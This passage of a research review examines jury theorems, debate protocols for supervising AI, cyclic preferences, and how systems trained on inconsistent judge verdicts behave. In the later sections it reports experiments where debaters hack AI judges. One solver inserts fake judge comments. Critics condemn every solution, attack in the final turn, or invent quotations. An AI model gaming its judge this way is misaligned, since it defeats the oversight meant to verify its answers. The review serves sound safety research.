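Condorcet also gave the classic reason to expect a panel to be more accurate than its members. His jury theorem of 1785 assumes that judges choose between two answers, one of them correct, that each judge has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), reviews this result and the many later theorems based on it.

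For three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

This is about 61% if each judge is right 57.6% of the time, as single judges were after a debate. The table gives the results for more votes. Its last column uses 44.4%, the accuracy after a debate of the single judges who started with a false general belief.

| Judges on the panel | Each right 57.6% of the time | Each right 44.4% of the time |
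|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.6% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 61% | 42% |
| 7 | 66% | 38% |
| 15 | 73% | 33% |
| 101 | 94% | 13% |

Carro and colleagues' result is close to what the theorem predicts. In the three experiments that supplied the judges for the voting groups, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after the debate. If three judges with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right 62.8% of the time. The actual majorities were right 62.5% of the time. This is consistent with independent errors, but 72 groups are too few to rule out moderately correlated ones.

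Extra votes also make a panel's verdict more repeatable, but they help little when the judges are weak and most when the judges are already fairly reliable. Two independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time agree on 51% of questions, and two panels of three such judges agree on 53%. With the 88% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' judges, agreement would rise from 79% to 92%.

Adding judges can also make a panel less accurate if some are much weaker than others. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and two others are right 55% of the time. Their majority is right only 70% of the time, so the developers would do better to use the best judge alone. If they knew each judge's accuracy, they could weight each vote by the log-odds of being right, and here the best judge would always outweigh the other two combined. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) studies a related system with two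 levels, experts and the judges who assess them. There is an optimal way to combine the votes if the accuracies are known and the judges are competent. When the accuracies were unknown, adding more than one judge rarely helped in simulations, and in some cases it was better to have no judges at all.

### Judges who share a weakness

The jury theorem fails when the same thing misleads many judges at once. Suppose 60% of debates are ordinary, and each judge is right about them 72% of the time. The other 40% contain a tempting falsehood, and each judge is right about them only 36% of the time. Overall, a single judge is right 57.6% of the time, a panel of three 60%, and a panel of 15 63%. A panel of 101 falls back to 60% because it gets almost every ordinary debate right and almost every misleading one wrong.

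In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem's two assumptions, competence and independence, are in "fundamental tension". In the example, the judges' errors on any one debate may well be independent, but we can't assume that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, because the debate may be misleading. If we average over all the debates, the judges are competent, but they tend to be wrong about the same ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups is an artefact of unjustified assumptions. They still defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable, although the fall from 63% to 60% shows that this claim requires some limit on how many questions are misleading.

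*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists several reasons why human supervisors make systematic errors. Some, such as "idiosyncratic priors", differ from person to person, so a vote can partly cancel them out. Voting helps much less with limited attention or a cognitive bias that most people share, such as a preference for the first argument. In the detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side came first and 41% when it came second. At those rates, a panel of three judges who all read the same order would be right 69% and 37% of the time, which widens the gap from 22 points to 32. Showing some of the judges the arguments in the opposite order would narrow the gap.

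The example in which 40% of debates are misleading also assumes that nobody chooses those debates on purpose, as a trained debater might. Voudouris, Witte and Akata warn in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris, of the UK AI Security Institute, also presented a finding at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* that debate can backfire when debaters exploit these errors. The problem is particularly serious in recursive debates, because a dishonest debater has many subclaims to choose from and may need only one on which judges are reliably wrong.

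According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. As an invented example, suppose there are three kinds of judge, each especially vulnerable to a different trick, and each trick fools 60% of the judges it is aimed at and 20% of the others. If all three members of a panel are of the same kind, the matching trick fools the majority 65% of the time. If the panel has one judge of each kind, any one trick fools the majority only 23% of the time, because it has to fool at least one judge it isn't aimed at. If all three kinds share a weakness, diversity gives no protection against a trick aimed at it.

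They leave four questions about jury design open: how well judges' confidence tracks their accuracy, how diverse the jury should be, whether its members should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI judges. Carro and colleagues offer some early evidence on each. Confidence weighting did best among people, but by a margin of only two groups. Discussion among people didn't help, and adding AI models to a discussion had no clear effect. The evidence on diversity comes only from AI judges.

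Carro and colleagues also point out that their debaters argued for assigned statements and could not search for claims that judges get wrong, so their results describe typical questions. Voudouris, Witte and Akata are mainly concerned with the worst claims a dishonest debater could reach, and nobody appears to have tested human juries against a debater trained to find such claims.

Independence is also hard to secure within debate protocols. Prover–estimator debate is a recursive protocol published by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in 2025. Its guarantee that an honest debater can win holds only if the split into subclaims is stable, meaning roughly that small errors about the subclaims don't change the answer. A majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim is one way to make it stable. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*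 points out that the protocol has no way to check that the pieces are independent. The post's author doesn't work on debate protocols, but the protocol's designers had already listed this as an open problem.

### Panels of AI judges

Shared errors are easy to see in panels made of copies of one model. Carro and colleagues built panels from Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to begin with a true or a false general belief. After the debate, the majority was right 95.5% of the time when two of the three copies began with the true belief, and 12.1% of the time when two began with the false one, the same as before the debate. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

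Discussion moved the AI judges toward the majority answer. After the debate, 25% of judges in the minority on a three-member panel changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Without that requirement, minority judges who had started with the true belief gave up the right answer slightly more often than minority judges who had started with the false belief adopted it.

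Panels of seven that mixed models and assigned personas improved from 58% to 64% during the discussion, while panels of seven identical models fell from 51% to 48%. Either the mix of models or the mix of personas might explain the benefit. The researchers did not test mixed panels that voted without discussion, a setup closer to the proposal for diverse juries.

### One right answer or one ranking

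The jury theorem and Carro and colleagues' voting results concern accuracy on separate two-answer questions, where no cycle is possible. The theorem also assumes that one answer is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption. That is reasonable when judges decide whether a company built a working reactor, but there may be no single correct answer when they decide which of two arguments is stronger.

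If arguments have a true order and each judge is independently more likely than not to get each pair right, a large enough panel will recover the whole ranking by majority vote. But the panel needs many members if there are three arguments and each judge is right about any one pair 57.6% of the time. A majority vote of three such judges is right about any one pair 61% of the time. If the panel's errors on different pairs are also independent, it gets all three pairs right only 23% of the time with three judges, and 83% of the time with 101.

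A panel whose judges use different standards is harder to trick, but its rankings can contain cycles. Three judges who all care only about logic will never produce a cycle, but a debater can fool them all with one clever fallacy. The panel in Condorcet's example, with one judge each for logic, evidence and clarity, is harder to fool but can produce a cycle. Developers can accept that risk if they only need the winner of each debate, but if they want to rank many arguments, they need another way to combine the judges' opinions.

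Weighting votes by confidence can still produce a circle, as it does when Condorcet's three judges are equally confident in all their verdicts. Adding up scores avoids circles because totals always form a ranking, possibly with ties. If each of these judges gives 2 points to the best argument, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst, A, B and C tie on 3 points each.

The drawback of ranking by points is that a weak third argument can decide which of the other two wins. Suppose three judges rank the arguments A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two. With C included, and two points for each first place and one for each second, A scores 6, B scores 7 and C scores 2, so B wins. A debater who wanted B to win could therefore add C, even though no judge ranks it first.

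The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule for combining judges' rankings into a group ranking must do at least one of the following: fail to produce a group ranking for some combinations of rankings, ignore a unanimous preference, let a third option affect the order of two others, or always follow the same judge. The theorem doesn't cover scores that carry more information than a ranking, but combining such scores requires the judges' scales to be comparable.

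## What happens when AI systems are trained on inconsistent verdicts, and what helps?

A judge's verdicts can be inconsistent in three ways, and each affects training differently. Random slips weaken the training signal but mostly average out. Debaters can learn to exploit a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers. No single score can represent a true cycle, however many verdicts developers collect. Systematic biases did the most visible damage in the debate-training experiments of 2026, which used AI judges.

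### How each fault changes the reward

Suppose a judge picks the better of two arguments 80% of the time and makes random errors otherwise. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the better argument gets an average reward of 0.8 and the worse one 0.2. The errors shrink the gap from 1 to 0.6 but don't reverse it, so a debater still does best by arguing well. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) therefore expect random errors to "wash out" during training and worry only about systematic ones.

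This holds only if debaters can't influence how often the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge picks the wrong winner in 10% of clear debates and 40% of confusing ones. A debater with the wrong answer then wins 10% of the time by being clear and 40% by being confusing. Each mistake is still random, but training will teach that debater to confuse the judge.

A debater trained on verdicts like those in Liu and colleagues' detective debates would gain about 8.6 percentage points whenever it used a rhetorical trick, whether or not its answer was right.

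Debaters can choose their style but usually not when they speak. If developers randomize the speaking order, an advantage for the first speaker helps good and bad arguments equally, so it acts much like random error in the verdicts. If one role always speaks last, that role gets any advantage of speaking last in every debate.

### Fitting one score to a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. If each argument gets a single score, as debaters do in Elo ratings, the best-fitting scores are equal and predict 50% for every pair. This is because the best-fitting scores make each argument's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If each argument is compared once with each of the other two, it wins 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 comparison on average, and equal scores also predict 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Training a system on these scores therefore does not favor any of the three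 arguments.

If some pairs are missing, the scores can be misleading. Suppose the developers never collected verdicts on A and C. The remaining data give odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, so the model predicts odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, for A over C, when A actually beats C only a third of the time. The trained system would settle on A only because of which pairs the developers compared.

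Complete data can mislead too. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. A wins most often overall, so it gets the highest score. A system trained to maximise the score would always produce A, even though the judge usually prefers C to A.

### A mixture that no rival beats

Developers can avoid the problem by replacing the score with a model that compares two outputs and predicts which one people will prefer. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on preference learning, defines this prediction as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one output to the other. Training then becomes a game in which two players each choose an output. Each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its output to the other player's, so the two payoffs always add up to 1.

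John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a game has a strategy that no rival beats more than half the time, if players may choose at random. This strategy is a *Nash equilibrium*. If one output beats all the others, the strategy is to produce that output every time.

For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time, the solution is to produce each argument a third of the time. A rival that always produces A then wins 50% of the time against A, 67% against B and 33% against C, which averages 50%. The same is true if the rival always produces B or always produces C.

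The lopsided cycle gives a more surprising answer:

| Argument | Average win rate against the other two | Place by Bradley–Terry score | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 1st | 1/6 |
| B | 35% | 3rd | 1/6 |
| C | 50% | 2nd | 2/3 |

The mixture is mostly C because C beats A, which would otherwise dominate. Each of the three arguments wins exactly 50% of the time against this mixture.

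*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues (2023) with first studying this approach to learning from human feedback. Munos and colleagues, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), developed a version that penalises a system for moving too far from a reference model, which also ensures the game has only one equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues (2024) proposed a related method in which a system competes with itself.

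Munos and colleagues also show that AI systems can beat each other in a circle even when the judge is perfectly consistent. In their example, the judge always prefers the higher number. One system outputs 2, 4 or 9 at random, another 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 5 times in 9. A cycle among debaters therefore doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts on individual arguments are circular. The best strategy in this example is to always output 9, which never loses.

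A cycle doesn't always prevent a clear winner, as the earlier example of a cycle among false answers showed, so developers who want only the best output can ignore some cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, however, that if no output beats all the others, there must be a cycle.

### How much do human preferences need this?

The case for equilibrium methods depends partly on how often human preferences are cyclic, and nobody appears to have published a rate for the data used to train reward models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes cyclic patterns as often present in feedback from varied groups, citing Tversky's experiments and Munos and colleagues. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) cites a 1954 paper by May. Tversky's experiments can't supply a general rate because they used selected participants.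 Cycles were rare in the pooled verdicts on short arguments.

Equilibrium methods also take more computation. A reward model can rank ten outputs with ten scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 45 predictions. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* tries to capture both ranked and circular preferences by splitting them into separate parts.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry model and cleans the data. Its developers put more labelling effort into sets of verdicts that are hard to order, such as cycles and near ties. If a cycle contradicts a reference reward model built to match human preferences, they correct its verdicts or give them less weight. If the reference model gives each output a single score, this procedure can remove real circular preferences along with mistakes.

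Equilibrium methods don't remove judges' biases. If people favour long answers, long answers win more comparisons and the equilibrium favours them too. In their 2026 training experiments on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues tested a setup close to Swamy and colleagues' idea of a system competing with itself. An AI judge compared two solutions from the same system and rewarded the one it preferred. The system learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. Each problem had a correct answer, so the test doesn't show whether equilibrium methods help with real cycles in judges' preferences.

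### Cycles in AI judges

Researchers have measured cycles more directly in AI judges, which often stand in for people. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chatbots' answers to the same instruction. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, twice each, and averaged the results.

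As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles for 20.9% to 22.9% of instructions, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference, so order bias can't explain them all.

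The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all instructions, so that no three of the 20 chatbots beat each other in a circle. Rankings still depended heavily on which chatbot served as the common opponent. When each of the 20 served in turn, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout.

Xu and colleagues then compared every chatbot with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. After they corrected for answer length, their ranking was slightly closer to one based on human votes than AlpacaEval's usual ranking was (a Kendall's τ of 0.863 against 0.821). Their method also used far more comparisons, so the improvement may come partly from the extra data.

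Newer AI judges repeat their verdicts fairly reliably if nobody argues with them. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on texts that were hard to classify. The models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers asked again, added random characters to the instructions or swapped the order of two arguments. The study didn't look for cycles.

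The models were much easier to sway with arguments. An AI persuader that adapted to the judge's replies over ten turns changed 62% to 91% of verdicts. Most changes were for the worse, but the persuader always argued against the judge's original verdict. If a judge starts out right 80% of the time and is equally likely to be swayed whether right or wrong, 80% of its changes will be for the worse. No opponent answered the persuader, so the test resembles consultancy more than debate.

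### What debaters learn from a flawed judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge was not trained during the experiment. When the solver worked without an opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy began to fall. It learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

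Training the solver against a critic largely prevented this. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because, on questions without known answers, developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

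The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its replies under fifty words, the critic behaved worse, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply raised its accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

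If judges' preferences were circular, debaters might cycle through the same arguments during training. A debater would switch to C to beat A, then to B to beat C, and then back to A to beat B. Kenton and colleagues looked for this by matching debaters from nearby stages of training. Each side improved against its opponent at first, but win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of training and showed no clear signs of cycling. These debates were about mathematics, where such cycles are unlikely, so contested arguments might give a different result.

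In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to exploit the judge by condemning every solution in strong language. In the longer debates, it often called the solution correct at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge slowed this but didn't stop it.

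The proposer's accuracy rose anyway. The training method probably explains part of this, because it compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards those that do better than average. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, for example, correct solutions still do better on average. A bias against all solutions therefore weakens the training signal without reversing it, though there would be no signal if the judge rejected every attempt. The published curves come from a single run of each method, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

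Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* by generating up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming questions and selecting those the judge preferred. Without a critic, this raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this problem, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Optimising the critic as well brought no statistically significant gain, so a critic may help even without much training.

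The mistakes that survive training may also be harder to find. Suppose 10% of a system's answers are wrong, and the judge can spot half of the mistakes. Training that removes only those cuts the error rate to about 5%, but the judge can't spot any that remain. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason mistakes in AI-generated research could be harder to catch than human mistakes.

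### When small errors about the parts change the whole

In recursive debates, small errors can also add up, and a dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that neither side can find the false one. For example, Alice might argue that a huge number is prime because it has no factor in any of ten ranges. Both debaters can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but finding a range that contains a factor may take far too long.

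*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the false claim in Alice's argument. He estimates the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true and Alice doesn't know which is false, she can't gain much by challenging him.

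This rule can also hurt an honest Alice. Suppose her argument depends on ten claims, all of them true, and Bob gives each a 95% chance of being true. Together, his estimates imply about a 60% chance that her argument is right (0.95¹⁰), even though each is five points too low and Alice can't point to any large mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such arguments with a *stability condition*. It requires that if every estimate for the parts changes by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than ρε. Their main theorem sets ρ to 1/2, so errors of five points in the parts could move the conclusion by at most 2.5 points. In the example, they move it by 40 points. If there were instead eleven claims, all true, and the conclusion required only a majority of them to hold, the same errors would lower its probability by less than a thousandth of a point.

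Alice's argument needs to be stable only if she is honest, because Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average without stability. But if Alice makes her argument stable through a majority vote, safety also depends on the pieces of evidence being independent.

People might introduce small errors of this kind if their answers changed with the wording or order of a question. Nobody seems to know how much this would matter. The UK AI Security Institute lists experiments with human subjects on small perturbations among the questions on which it knows of no prior work. *Jagged Judges* tested AI judges with similar changes, but measured single verdicts rather than the outcome of a recursive debate.

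In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI systems on prover–estimator debate and report that it consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Their debaters started from a model with only one billion parameters, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the result is only weak evidence about how the protocol would work with capable debaters.

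### What the safety case asks of people

Buhl and colleagues describe how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research assistant is safe to use inside an AI company. One step is to show that the system earns the most reward by giving correct answers. This requires that people's judgements contain little systematic error, and that the AI model trained to imitate those judgements adds little more.

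The assumption is about correctness rather than consistency, so a judge who makes random mistakes can satisfy it, while one who always picks the longer argument can't. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges with trial debates in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. But they warn that the results may not carry over to other subjects, and they don't know how much systematic error is acceptable. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to establish, and they provide no evidence for stability.

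In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues likewise argue that researchers have studied these human judgements too little. They list biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

### Which remedy helps with which fault?

Five common remedies work on different faults:

| Remedy | Random slips | Systematic tilts | True cycles |
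|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated judging | Averages them out | Leaves them in place | Makes them easier to identify |
| Order balancing | Helps only by adding verdicts | Cancels order effects, but not style effects | Leaves them in place |
| Explicit criteria | May reduce them | May reduce style effects | May reduce or create them |
| Confidence weighting | Gives uncertain verdicts less weight | Fails if judges are confidently wrong | Leaves them in place |
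| Triad checks | Find some of them | Miss them if they produce a ranking | Find them |

**Repeated judging** works well if the slips are independent. If a judge slips 20% of the time, the majority verdict is wrong about 10% of the time with three attempts and 6% with five. People may remember their earlier answer, which would make repeats less useful. Kenton and colleagues took eight votes from an AI judge on each solution, but the solver without an opponent still exploited the judge because all eight votes shared the same weakness.

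**Order balancing** has the clearest evidence. Xu and colleagues compared showing each pair in both orders with choosing one order at random. Using both orders cut cycles by 17% to 44% with GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased them with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, relied so heavily on position that its two verdicts often cancelled out, leaving a preference so close to 50% that small fluctuations could decide the winner.

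**Explicit criteria** have produced mixed results. Giving the AI judge a checklist slightly reduced cycles in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its order bias but increased cycles. Judges who only count how many criteria each argument wins can also create cycles.

**Confidence weighting** can mean giving less weight to a person's uncertain verdicts, or to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute lists both as open questions for training. In Carro and colleagues' simulated panels, confidence-weighted votes did only slightly better than simple majorities. Agreement among several judges may be a better guide than one judge's stated confidence. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority on a panel of AI judges was the best inexpensive predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure.

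**Triad checks** are useful only with an estimate of how many cycles slips would cause. If a judge has a fixed ranking and slips with probability e on every pair, a triad looks circular with probability

(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

If a judge has an independent chance e of slipping on each comparison, slips alone should make a share e(1 − e) of triads circular. Two verdicts on the same pair differ at twice that rate, 2e(1 − e), so a judge who changes 10% of verdicts when asked again should produce about 5% circular triads. A much higher rate suggests an order effect, a real circular preference or standards that change between comparisons.

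Developers who find too many cycles can throw the verdicts away, as Potash and colleagues did with passages from web searches. *ELSPR* (2025) uses a graph of verdicts to remove cycles from the data used to train AI judges. Developers would learn more by asking the judge about the same triads again, in balanced order, before removing anything. Cycles caused by slips will mostly disappear. If a cycle remains, one score per argument can't describe that judge's preferences, and the developers have to decide whether they need a ranking at all.
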